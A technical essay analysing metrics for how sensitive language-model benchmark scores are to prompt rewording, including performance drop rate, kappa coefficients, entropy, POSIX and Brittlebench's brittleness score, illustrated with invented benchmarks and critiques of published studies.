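On multiple-choice questions, a model that has lost track of the question will still get some answers right by guessing. Suppose a rewording makes the model guess on a share h of the items, regardless of whether it would have solved them. If clean accuracy is C and the chance level is c, accuracy under the altered prompt is (1−h)C + hc. Solving for h gives

h = (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance level).

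This is PDR with the chance level subtracted from both scores. If all questions have four options, it gives 29% on A and 57% on B, which widens the gap between them. The correction has a larger effect on B because guessing would account for 25 of B's 60 points of clean accuracy.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report the complement of this measure, which is the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps. They removed all the nouns from questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The task has three possible answers, so the chance level is 33%. OLMo 3 32B kept 70% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and 19% on ANLI, a harder one. These figures imply accuracies of roughly 72% and 39% without nouns. Ordinary PDR would be about 19% on MNLI and 37% on ANLI, compared with 30% and 81% after subtracting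 chance. (Removing nouns also destroys information, so a robust model needn't keep its accuracy.)

Subtracting chance works poorly when a model doesn't guess evenly. When nouns were removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them. By raw accuracy it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but this rose to 49% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its preference for one answer. Accuracy can also fall below chance, which makes the measured loss exceed 100%. This happened to the OLMo 3 models on parts of ANLI when the words were shuffled.

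### Low and zero clean scores

Relative loss becomes unstable when its denominator, the clean score, is small. Xu and colleagues ran each model once on 25 clean tasks per benchmark, and Qwen3.8-Max solved three of the Toolathlon tasks, or 12%. Its score under perturbation was 7.1%, so its relative loss was 41%. One more success in the clean run would have raised the loss to 56%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 11%.

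The size of the ratio doesn't determine whether a drop is statistically significant. In *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026), random changes to the prompt lowered accuracy by 10.0% of the baseline for LLaMA-3.2-1B and by 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, but the paper labels only the LLaMA result "not significant".

Gains in accuracy cause more trouble than losses, because PDR can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If accuracy rises from 2% to 20%, PDR is −9, which offsets nine drops to zero accuracy in an average. Something similar happened when Zhu and colleagues tested word-swapping attacks designed for T5-large on Vicuna-13B. The average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67, which taken literally means that the attacks more than doubled Vicuna's accuracy on average.

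They had already excluded three of their nine models for poor performance on clean prompts. One of these, Cerebras-GPT, had a clean accuracy of zero on four datasets, where PDR is undefined. But they kept Vicuna, which got 21% on SST-2, a set of film reviews with two possible labels. Subtracting chance accuracy from the clean score would make the problem worse here, because the denominator would be 21 − 50 = −29 points and a further loss of accuracy would count as a gain.

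If we calculate PDR item by item from right/wrong scores, it is undefined for any item that the model gets wrong under the clean prompt, because we would be dividing by 0. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by adding up the scores over the whole dataset before dividing. When comparing individual tasks, Xu and colleagues instead divide each item's change by the model's mean clean score over all items. The average of these values is the ordinary PDR.

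Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use an item-level PDR as a secondary measure, but the formula in their appendix appears to have the ratio upside down. It reads 1 − (original score / variant score), although they say they follow Zhu and colleagues. If each item is scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this formula divides by zero when an item goes from right to wrong, and it gives a PDR of 1, meaning a total loss of accuracy, when an item goes from wrong to right. Inverting the ratio would fix the direction, but the PDR would still be undefined for items that the model gets wrong under the original prompt. The appendix gives no rule for these items.

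The inversion may not have affected their results. They treat each configuration in turn as the original and average over these choices, so every pair of configurations appears in both orders. Both versions of the formula therefore give the same average if the code handles undefined ratios the same way in each. If the code counts undefined ratios as zero, the result is about half the PromptSensiScore, which is not adjusted for accuracy.

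### Which prompt counts as clean

PDR also depends on which prompt we call clean. If variant 6 is the clean prompt and variant 1 the altered one on both datasets, PDR is −27% on A and −50% on B. Under Sheps's rule, we should now count errors, because the rewording helps. It corrects 80% of the errors on A and 33% on B, so the model looks more sensitive on A. In medicine, no treatment is a natural baseline, but prompts have no equivalent because every prompt has some wording.

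Researchers who choose a good prompt as the clean one will find larger losses. Zhu and colleagues wrote ten prompts of each type for every dataset and attacked the three that performed best. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, with a true accuracy of 80%, and their measured accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best three will average about 83%, so another equally good prompt would show a PDR of nearly 4% even though the wording makes no difference.

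The altered prompts are often the worst researchers could find. *PromptRobust* made about 100 passes through the dataset, on average, to generate each attack, searching for wording that made the model fail. *Beyond Surface Alignment* takes the worst case over several altered versions of each problem, and the relative drop grew with the number of versions. It recommends five versions as a compromise between the amount of testing and its severity. PDR doesn't correct for how the altered prompts were chosen, so values from studies with different search methods are not comparable even at equal clean accuracy.

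Using each prompt in turn as the clean one makes gains outweigh losses, even though it seems fairer than choosing a single clean prompt. Each difference in accuracy between two prompts counts once as a loss and once as a gain, and the gain is divided by the lower score. Averaged over all ordered pairs of different variants, the dataset-level PDR is −1.6% on A and −4.6% on B, which taken at face value would mean that rewording improves the model on both benchmarks.

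### Gains that hide losses

Like the spread, PDR does not reflect changes that cancel across items. It would be zero on both A and B if the model succeeded on half of the unstable items only under variants 1 to 5 and on the other half only under variants 6 to 10.

In the public health study, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed their answers on about 19.5% of items under the same type of perturbation, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 6 points and GPT-4.1-Nano's by 8. The study attributes the difference to Qwen2.5-7B switching more often between wrong answers. Its accuracy would also fall less if it corrected more wrong answers.

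The attack success rate avoids the cancellation by taking only the items that the model gets right under the clean prompt and measuring the share it gets wrong after the change. *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it alongside PDR, though the printed formula divides item by item, so it is undefined for items with a wrong clean answer. With the unstable items split in half as above, the attack success rate is 12% on A (10 of 85) and 20% on B (10 of 50), while PDR is zero on both. But the attack success rate counts every change from right to wrong as harm, including changes due to chance, so a model with some randomness in its answers would have a positive rate even if the altered prompt were identical to the clean one.

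## Correcting agreement for chance and for the number of possible answers

A model's results under two prompts can match on most items even if the model isn't stable at all. Suppose a model gets 95% of a dataset right under each prompt, but its errors fall on random items each time. The results still match on 90.5% of the items, because both answers are usually right. At 50% accuracy, random errors would give 50% agreement.

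Researchers who compare human raters have this problem too. Two doctors who each call 95% of scans healthy will agree about most scans even if neither of them looks at the images. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To measure prompt sensitivity, we treat each prompt variant as a rater, so a low kappa means high sensitivity.

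On each of the invented benchmarks A and B, variants 1 and 6 give the same result on 80% of items. Their accuracies on A are 95% and 75%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725, and kappa is 0.27. On B, their accuracies are 60% and 40%, so chance agreement is 0.48, and kappa is 0.62.

### Fleiss' kappa and the PromptSensiScore

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of raters. The raters can also be repeated runs of one model, as in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025). Observed agreement is the share of pairs of answers that match, averaged over items. If every answer counts only as right or wrong, this equals 1 − PSS, because PSS is the share of pairs that don't match.

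For chance agreement, draw two results at random from the whole table, ignoring which items they belong to. Both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1−p)², which adds up to 1 − 2p(1−p). Putting the two terms into the formula gives

κ = 1 − PSS / (2p(1−p)).

The denominator is the PSS we would expect if the model had the same chance of success on every item and each result were independent. It is also close to the maximum PSS for a given p(1−p), so Fleiss' kappa rescales PSS by roughly its maximum. With m variants, the exact maximum is larger than the denominator by a factor of m/(m−1), so kappa can fall slightly below zero, to −1/(m−1).

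The value of 2p(1−p) is 0.255 on A and 0.5 on B, and kappa is 0.56 on A and 0.78 on B. Kappa makes the model look more sensitive on A, whereas PDR made it look more sensitive on B.

Kappa removes some distortions. If a model guesses independently under each prompt, its PSS depends on the number of options, but its kappa is always about 0. Kappa also keeps high accuracy from hiding a bad format. The model from the first section that fails more than half the items under one of its 12 variants counts as highly robust by PSS, but its kappa is −0.05.

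However, kappa assumes that an equally robust model would have a PSS proportional to p(1−p). This would be true if a rewording sometimes made the model respond as though it had received a different item, drawn at random from the same dataset. Few real failures happen this way. For example, an answer that the marking program can't read is marked wrong however easy the dataset is.

### Human-checked answers on six datasets

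Hua and colleagues published both kappa and a stricter raw measure for the same answers. To check their automatic scoring, they had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets, under 12 prompt templates.

| Dataset | Model | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 0.788 |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 0.765 |
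| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 0.725 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 0.786 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 0.726 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 0.671 |
| All six combined | both | 73% | 0.813 |

ARC-Challenge is much steadier than MATH by the raw measure, with 86% of questions unaffected compared with 68%, but MATH is slightly ahead by kappa. A kappa difference of 0.02 means little with 50 questions, so the correction is better described as removing the gap than reversing it. Different models answered the two sets of questions, so we can't tell from either column whether the differences come from the datasets or the models.

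High accuracy on ARC-Challenge probably explains most of the change. Gemma-2 got about 90% right on the full dataset, so the expected disagreement, 2p(1−p), is about 0.18. If its accuracy on the 50 questions was similar, its PSS there was about 0.04. On MATH, 16 questions had mixed results, and each adds at least one sixth to the sum, so PSS was at least 0.053. The answers therefore probably changed more often on MATH, but kappa divides PSS by the expected disagreement, which is larger there.

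Kappa is higher in the last row of the table, where the six datasets are combined, than in any other row. Combining the datasets doesn't change any answers, and the combined PSS is the average of the six. But some datasets are easy and others hard, so the pooled results vary more between questions, which makes kappa's denominator larger. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard material tends to have a higher kappa than its parts.

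Hua and colleagues take kappa values above 0.6 as strong evidence that correctness doesn't vary much between templates. That threshold seems too low for GPQA Diamond, where kappa is 0.67 and almost half the questions had a different result under at least one template.

### Comparing answers instead of right/wrong scores

Kappa can also compare the answers themselves, which corrects for the number of options. A model that guesses uniformly at random repeats its answer under a second prompt 50% of the time if there are two options and 10% if there are ten. Chance agreement is also 50% and 10%, so kappa is 0 in both cases. If a model favours one option, chance agreement rises.

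*The ICL Consistency Test* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) is a benchmark that uses this version of kappa. It presents 600 items from each of the datasets ANLI and MNLI in 96 setups. The setups differ in features such as the instruction, the number of solved examples and whether all the examples have the same label. For each feature, kappa measures the agreement between the model's answers with and without it, while the other features stay fixed.

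They tested eight models on ANLI: four sizes of LLaMA and four of Alpaca, which is LLaMA with extra training to follow instructions. No model had a kappa above 0.75 for any feature. Alpaca was generally more consistent than LLaMA, and only Alpaca's consistency improved with size.

Weber and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated kappa for the smaller LLaMA models, which tended to give most items the same label. Kappa should already correct for this within a single pair of setups. But the test appears to pool answers from many setups before computing kappa, which can undo the correction. If a model always answers "true" under one instruction and always "false" under another, regardless of the number of examples, the pooled kappa for changing the number of examples is 1, even though the model hasn't distinguished between any of the items.

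A companion study with 1,536 setups, *Mind the instructions* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023), tried to make kappa less dependent on accuracy. It counts only items that the model gets right in at least one of the two setups being compared. This discards every item with two wrong answers, whether or not those answers match. On the remaining items, the answers match only when both are right, so observed agreement becomes

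items right in both setups / items right in at least one.

For variants 1 and 6, this is 75/95 = 0.79 on A and 40/60 = 0.67 on B. With four options that are equally common among the answers, chance agreement is 0.25, and kappa is 0.72 on A and 0.56 on B. The restriction reverses the order that Fleiss' kappa gave.

Counting only items the model gets right in at least one setup stops a weak model from losing points for switching between wrong answers, or gaining them for repeating one. However, the score still depends strongly on accuracy. If a model with accuracy p succeeded on a random set of items each time, the share of these items it got right in both setups would be p/(2−p). This is 0.74 at 85% accuracy and 0.33 at 50%, and subtracting the chance that two labels match doesn't remove the difference. The restriction also works only when comparing the answers themselves. If we applied it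 to right/wrong scores, no item would be wrong in both setups, and kappa could never be positive.

### When nearly all answers are alike

Kappa can be close to zero even when the raters almost always agree, if nearly all their ratings are the same. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox. Suppose a model answers 100 items under ten variants and makes one error in the 1,000 results. Its PSS is 0.002 and the disagreement expected by chance, 2p(1−p), is 0.001998, so Fleiss' kappa is −0.001. Two prompts with accuracies of 100% and 99% have a Cohen's kappa of exactly 0, and so do two prompts with accuracies of 100% and 60%.

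This happens in practice. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the reported kappa was 0.00 both times. The second zero must be a convention, because kappa is 0/0 when every rating is identical. Kappa is also unstable in this range because observed and chance agreement are so close that a small change in either can change kappa a lot, even making it negative (*From Judgments to Issues*, 2026).

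*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) therefore left out Fleiss' kappa when testing a method for training models to answer consistently. The paper reports raw agreement, the share of answer pairs that match, which *SCORE* calls the consistency rate. Raw agreement is easy to interpret and remains reliable near 100%, but a model can score highly by giving every item the same label, so the paper also reports F1, a measure of accuracy that combines missed cases and false alarms.

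Their results show why the second number is necessary. Before the extra training, Qwen2.5-3B had a raw agreement of 85% on both RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its F1 was 78 on RTE and 11 on WiC. The model probably answered "no" to nearly every WiC question, so kappa would have been close to zero there and much higher on RTE. Training raised agreement on WiC to 87% but lowered F1 to 10, so raw agreement alone would have shown an improvement.

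Computing F1 requires the right answers, which aren't always available. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) used three prompts to extract 17 facts from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the notes record a particular event. The possible values were "yes", "no" and "not documented", and for most of the facts "not documented" was by far the most common. Two prompts could therefore agree on nearly every patient whether they missed the same rare cases or different ones, so Murin used Cohen's kappa. The median kappa was 0.69 for a small model and 0.68 for a larger one.

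Murin left out any fact with fewer than ten "yes" answers across all the prompts, because kappa is too unreliable with so few. Kappa also depends on how researchers define the categories. In this study, merging "no" and "not documented" into one category removed most of the disagreement between prompts, without changes to the prompts or the model.

Other coefficients keep kappa's formula but change the chance term. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which assumes that all categories are equally common, so chance agreement between two categories is always 0.5. In Gwet's AC1, the chance term shrinks as one category comes to dominate. For right/wrong scores it is 2p(1−p), which is the chance *disagreement* in Fleiss' kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that AC1 tends to be more stable than kappa when categories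 are unbalanced, and that some recent studies report both.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement on A | Score on A | Chance agreement on B | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.745 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.255 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The observed agreement is 0.889 in every row, but depending on the coefficient, the model is more sensitive on A, equally sensitive on both, or more sensitive on B. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that we never observe chance agreement, because it follows from a model of how the ratings would fall if there were no real agreement. It also cites Vach and Gerke's warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is being estimated rather than fixing the estimate of the same quantity.

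Raw agreement is the better measure for someone who wants to know how often a rewording will change an answer. Kappa is more useful when the rare answers matter, as in Murin's study, or when a model might be ignoring its input. It is a poor choice for datasets that models answer almost perfectly, because a few errors then determine the result.

### Entropy over the possible answers

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a score for classification tasks that also needs no right answers. They rephrase the prompt many times (30 in their experiments) and find the share of rephrasings that lead to each class. The sensitivity of an item is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum:

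sensitivity = −(sum over classes of share × ln(share)) / ln(C),

where C is the number of classes. Sensitivity is 0 if the model always picks the same class and 1 if it picks all the classes equally often. The dataset's score is the average over items. A model that guesses at random scores about 1 whether there are two classes or 14, so the division removes the effect of the number of classes for guessing.

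The score for milder instability depends on the number of classes. If a model's predictions are split evenly between two classes, the entropy is ln 2 = 0.69, which gives a sensitivity of 1 on a task with two classes but only 0.26 on a task with 14. Predictions for a single item seldom spread across all 14 classes, so the score will probably make tasks with many classes look steadier.

Dividing the entropy by ln C can change the order of datasets by sensitivity in the published results. With the simplest prompts, Llama-3-70B has a sensitivity of 0.157 on RTE, which has two classes, and 0.127 on TREC, a question-classification dataset with six. Multiplying by ln C recovers the undivided entropy, about 0.11 on RTE and 0.23 on TREC. The model appears slightly more sensitive on RTE than on TREC with the division, but about half as sensitive without it.

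Normalised entropy also depends on the number of prompts. Three prompts can produce at most three different answers, so on a 14-class task the score can't exceed 0.42. This is why Murin, who had only three prompts, preferred kappa.

A score calculated without the correct answers can still depend on difficulty. On a task with two labels, two answers differ exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, so accuracy limits how much the answers can disagree, just as it limits PSS. At 95% mean accuracy, normalised entropy on such a task can't exceed 0.29.

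Sensitivity scores also tend to be higher on items that people find ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) classified texts with 64 prompts and measured disagreement by Gini impurity, which for two labels is PSS multiplied by 63/64. Disagreement between prompts often rose with disagreement between human annotators, though the strength and direction of the relation varied by model. A model would therefore often look more sensitive on a dataset with more ambiguous texts. On benchmarks A and B, normalised entropy does not adjust for accuracy. With four options, it is 0.10 on both if the model always repeats its wrong answers and alternates between two answers on each unstable item.

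### Likelihoods of whole responses

Classes and options don't exist for open-ended tasks, where two good answers may share few words. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to its own responses. They first generate a response to each variant of a prompt. Then they calculate how probable each response would have been under every other variant. For a response y to prompt x, and another variant x′, the change is

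|ln(P(y given x′) / P(y given x))| / number of tokens in y.

(Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model produces.) POSIX is the average of this quantity over all ordered pairs of variants, then over all items. A value of 0 means that no response became more or less likely under another variant. A value of 1 means that the probability per token typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

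Like entropy, POSIX can be computed without knowing the right answers, and it can detect a drop in the model's confidence even when the response stays the same. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that using ratios makes it comparable across prompt sets and models, and dividing by length does the same for responses of different lengths.

Both claims need qualification. The experiments used eight models, with responses of up to five tokens on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and up to 30 on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. When the prompt template changed, POSIX averaged 1.24 on MMLU and 0.20 on Alpaca. But if all responses ran to their full length, the total change in log-probability was about 6.2 on MMLU and 5.9 on Alpaca. The apparent sixfold difference comes almost entirely from dividing by the number of tokens, which is 5 for MMLU and 30 for Alpaca.

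Dividing by length is fair if a new prompt affects every token about equally. But if the prompt mainly affects the first few words, which then largely determine the rest, a longer response would lower POSIX without the model being any less sensitive to the prompt.

POSIX also doesn't adjust for the kind of rewording. For Llama-2 7B on MMLU, the score was 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for new templates. Taking ratios puts these values on a common scale, but a study that uses more templates will still report a higher score.

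Difficulty still affects POSIX too, because a response that is nearly certain under every variant adds almost nothing to the average, and such responses are probably more common on easy items. The score also depends on the model's general confidence. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 90% under one prompt and 10% under another, with one alternative taking up the rest. Its log-probability changes by ln 9, or about 2.2. If a second model's odds were the square of the first's, the same answer would have probabilities of 98.8% and 1.2%, and the change would be 4.4, although both models prefer the same answer under each prompt. Chatterjee and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often had a higher POSIX than their base versions, especially on Alpaca, and more extreme probabilities could account for part of this.

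With 21 variants per item, POSIX requires 420 comparisons, and it can't be computed for models whose developers don't release token probabilities. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures, as a percentage, how much changing the template alters the effects that combinations of words have on the output. Across 50 open models, this score agreed well with output consistency, so it may also depend on accuracy, as output consistency does.

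## Measuring the share of variance that comes from the prompt

A model's scores of 0 (wrong) and 1 (right) vary because some items are harder for it than others, and because it answers some items correctly under one prompt wording but not another. *Brittlebench*, by Angelika Romanou and colleagues, measures how much of the variance comes from each source and defines the brittleness score as the share that comes from the prompt.

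To derive the score, pick an item and a prompt variant at random and call the result Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As before, q is the share of variants under which the model gets that item right, and p is its mean accuracy. The gap between Y and the mean accuracy has two parts:

Y − p = (Y − q) + (q − p).

Now square both sides and average over the whole table. The cross term, 2(Y − q)(q − p), averages to zero, because q is the average of Y on each item. What remains is known as the law of total variance:

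p(1−p) = the average over items of q(1−q) + the variance of q between items.

This is the equation from the first section that explained why scores fall short of their ceiling, with the terms rearranged. The average of q(1−q) is the within-item variance, which Romanou and colleagues attribute to the prompt. They attribute the variance of q between items to difficulty. For one model on one benchmark,

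brittleness = the average of q(1−q) / p(1−p).

Brittleness is 0 if the wording never affects whether an answer is right, and 1 if every item has the same q, so that all the variation is within items. Brittleness doesn't change if an answer switches from one wrong answer to another.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) splits the variance in the same way, but uses repeated runs of the model instead of rewordings. Wang uses the two parts mainly to work out how large a difference between two models must be before luck is an unlikely explanation. That calculation needs the variances themselves, whereas brittleness is a ratio, so its value depends as much on the variation between items as on the effect of the prompt.

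| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Within-item variance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Variance between items | 0.0775 | 0.20 |
| Total variance, p(1−p) | 0.1275 | 0.25 |
| Brittleness | 0.39 | 0.20 |

The invented benchmarks A and B have the same within-item variance, but brittleness is about twice as high on A. B has many more items that always fail, so its items differ more from one another, and the same within-item variance makes up a smaller share of its total variance.

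### The same information as Fleiss' kappa

Fleiss' kappa also made the model look more sensitive on A. This is no coincidence. With m variants, PSS is 2m/(m−1) times the within-item variance, and kappa is 1 − PSS/(2p(1−p)). Substituting one into the other gives

κ = 1 − (m/(m−1)) × brittleness.

With ten variants, a brittleness of 0.39 on A converts to a kappa of 0.56, and 0.20 on B converts to 0.78, matching the values in the previous section. For one model on one benchmark, the two methods therefore give the same information. With a fixed number of variants, they always rank benchmarks the same way.

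The link to Fleiss' kappa gives brittleness a fairly concrete meaning. For right/wrong results, kappa is the correlation between the results of two different, randomly drawn prompt variants on the same item. When brittleness is low, results from one prompt predict well which items the model will get right under another.

Like kappa, brittleness can be misleading for very accurate models. If a model answers 100 items under ten variants and gets ten of the 1,000 results wrong, each on a different item, its accuracy is 99% but its brittleness is 0.91.

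### Half the variance for open models, less for commercial ones

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on eight benchmarks. The models were GPT-5 in its minimal thinking mode, Claude Opus 4.5, three Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion. Six of the benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, GPQA, ARC, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). The other two are HumanEval, where the model writes code, and GSM8K, where it works out the solution to a math problem. The variance shares cover the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

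The prompt set contained 15 kinds of change, including typos, extra line breaks, emotional appeals and paraphrases. Some of these could damage a question, so three experts checked samples of the four riskiest kinds to see whether each altered question still had enough information to lead to the same answer. GPT-5 did the same for 2,400 more.

The prompt accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models, large and small, and somewhat more than a quarter for the two commercial models. The prompt's share was over half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between items dominated on ARC, TruthfulQA, LogiQA and MathQA.

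These are shares of the variance in single right-or-wrong results, not in benchmark scores. If gains and losses on A's unstable items cancelled out, accuracy would be 85% under every variant, but brittleness would still be 0.39.

The commercial models' lower share is good evidence that their results changed less often. Their accuracy under the altered prompts averaged about 77% for Claude and 70% for GPT-5, so their average total variance can't exceed about 0.18 and 0.21, compared with a limit of 0.25 for a model at 50%. Since both the share and the total are smaller, the within-item variance is smaller too. *Brittlebench* also reports unusually large losses of accuracy for GPT-5. This is compatible with less frequent changes because brittleness counts both improvements and declines, whereas improvements reduce the net loss of accuracy.

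Converting to kappa lets us compare these figures with Hua and colleagues' human-checked results. Their kappas of 0.67 to 0.79 on single datasets correspond to a brittleness of between 0.19 and 0.30. On GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's harder questions, brittleness is 0.30, whereas Romanou and colleagues found it was above 0.5 on GPQA. The conversion removes only the difference between the formulas. The studies also used different models, prompts and marking methods, any of which could explain the gap.

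### Brittleness depends on the mix of easy and hard items

The item part of the decomposition measures how much the items *differ* in difficulty, although Romanou and colleagues present the decomposition as a way to separate the difficulty of the data from sensitivity to the prompt. A dataset can be very hard without its items differing much. If a model had a 30% chance of success on every item of a benchmark, the item part would be close to zero and brittleness close to 1.

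This makes the score depend on items whose results aren't affected by wording. The example below shows the effect on benchmark A of adding or removing items whose results never change.

| Change to benchmark A | Within-item variance | Total variance | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.128 | 0.39 |
| Add 100 items that always succeed | 0.025 | 0.069 | 0.36 |
| Add 100 items that always fail | 0.025 | 0.244 | 0.10 |
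| Remove all 80 stable items | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The model and its answers to the 20 unstable items are the same in every row. Adding very easy items barely changes brittleness here, because both variances fall by about half. Adding impossible items cuts brittleness to about a quarter of its original value. Adding items whose results never change halves PSS, whether those items are easy or impossible.

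Benchmark designers often make a change like the one in the last row on purpose, dropping items that every model solves or every model fails because those items can't help rank models. The filtered benchmark will probably have higher brittleness than the original, but the increase isn't evidence that models handle its wording worse.

Using the same items for every model doesn't solve the problem, because difficulty here means difficulty for a particular model. Suppose A and B are the same benchmark, with B showing results for last year's model and A for this year's. The new model solves 35 items that the old one always failed, and 20 items are unstable for both. Although those 35 items are the only change, brittleness rises from 0.20 to 0.39, while the performance drop rate (PDR) falls from 33% to 21%.

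Brittleness is the right measure of how large the effect of wording is compared with the differences between items. It doesn't show whether a model would be more sensitive to wording on one benchmark than on another if both were equally difficult.

### Why benchmarks near 50% accuracy count most

Romanou and colleagues calculate a model's overall brittleness score by summing its within-item variances across all benchmarks and dividing by the sum of its total variances. For a benchmark's score, they sum across models instead. Each score is an average of the separate shares, with each share weighted by p(1−p).

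The combined score for A and B is 0.10/0.3775, or 0.26. This is lower than 0.30, the plain average of A's 0.39 and B's 0.20, because B has two thirds of the weight. A benchmark on which the model is 95% accurate has a weight of 0.0475, less than a fifth of the weight of a benchmark on which it is 50% accurate.

Adding the variances across benchmarks before computing the share has two advantages. Shares from benchmarks that a model has almost mastered can be very unstable, as the example of a 99% accurate model with a brittleness of 0.91 suggests, and adding first gives them little weight. It also avoids a problem that appeared when Hua and colleagues pooled six datasets and got a higher kappa than on any single one. Pooling A and B into one table of 200 items would lower brittleness to 0.23, because the difference in average accuracy between the benchmarks would count as variation between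 items. Adding variances computed within each benchmark leaves that difference out.

The drawback is that the weights differ from model to model. Suppose two models both have a brittleness of 0.6 on an easy benchmark and 0.2 on a hard one.

| | Accuracy on the easy benchmark | Accuracy on the hard benchmark | Overall brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 95% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Weaker model | 50% | 25% | 0.43 |

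The hard benchmark accounts for most of the stronger model's score, and the easy one for most of the weaker model's, so the weaker model looks much more brittle overall. This effect could explain some of the gap between commercial and open models in *Brittlebench*. One could check by comparing the models' shares on each benchmark, or by combining the shares with fixed weights.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) raises a similar concern about noise from training. It compares eight versions of a small model that differ only in their random seeds, to test whether some benchmarks are really noisier than others or only seem noisier because the model's accuracy on them is nearer 50%. On MMLU, the noisiest items tended to be those where the gap between the options' probabilities was smallest. For HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, the paper traces the remaining noise to wrong options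 that are almost as probable as the right one, so that a tiny disturbance changes which option ranks first. Rewording a prompt is also a small disturbance, so a benchmark with closely matched options might well have a larger within-item variance whatever the model's accuracy on it.

### Is a benchmark with a high share saturated?

Romanou and colleagues interpret the high shares on MMLU and GPQA as "a saturation effect". They suggest that many models have reached a similar level of competence on these benchmarks, so they now differ mainly in their robustness to wording.

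This doesn't follow from the shares, because each model's variance is split separately before the parts are added up, so neither part compares one model with another. If one model scored 90% on a benchmark and another scored 40%, the 50-point difference would not be counted in the benchmark's brittleness. A better test would compare the differences between models with the changes that rewording causes. *Brittlebench* has some evidence of this kind, since a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but that figure covers all the benchmarks together.

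GPQA is an awkward example of saturation because the open models tested by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues averaged only 45% on it. Some stronger models may have mastered GPQA, but they would have little influence on its brittleness. A model with 90% accuracy has a weight of 0.09, compared with about 0.25 for a model at 45%, and six of the eight models in *Brittlebench* are open-weight models of moderate size.

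Guessing could explain GPQA's high share more simply. Suppose a model knows 27% of the answers to a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest again under each prompt. Its accuracy is about 45%, and its brittleness approaches 0.55 as the number of prompt variants grows. If it knew 90% of the answers, its brittleness would approach only 0.27. In this simple case, a high share suggests that the benchmark is too hard for the model, which is the opposite of saturation.

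MMLU needs another explanation. The models tested by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues averaged 76% on it, and at that accuracy the same calculation gives a brittleness of about 0.33, well below a half. Saturation might contribute, but then we would expect the prompt's share to be high on ARC too, since Gemma-2 gets about 90% of even ARC's harder questions right. Instead, ARC was among the benchmarks where differences between items dominated.

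The answer format may partly explain why the share is high only on MMLU and GPQA. *Brittlebench* uses the benchmark versions in the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program. In the standard versions, the model chooses an option's letter on MMLU and GPQA. On the other four benchmarks, the program compares how probable the model finds the full text of each answer. Extra line breaks or quotation marks may disturb the choice of a letter more than the choice of a whole answer. Scoring MMLU both ways would test this.

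### Effects on all items and effects on particular items

Within-item variance can arise because a bad prompt variant lowers accuracy across the dataset, or because different items do well under different variants. Romanou and colleagues treat the variants as nested within items, as though each item had its own set of rewordings. This suits paraphrases and typing errors, which differ from one question to the next. It suits line breaks less well, because every question gets the same ones and their average effect on the whole dataset is worth knowing.

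If every item has the same variants, we can separate the two sources by subtracting the variance of accuracy across variants from the within-item variance. On both A and B, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.10, so its variance is 0.01. The other 0.04 of the 0.05 within-item variance is specific to items. If gains and losses on the unstable items cancelled out, all 0.05 would be specific to items.

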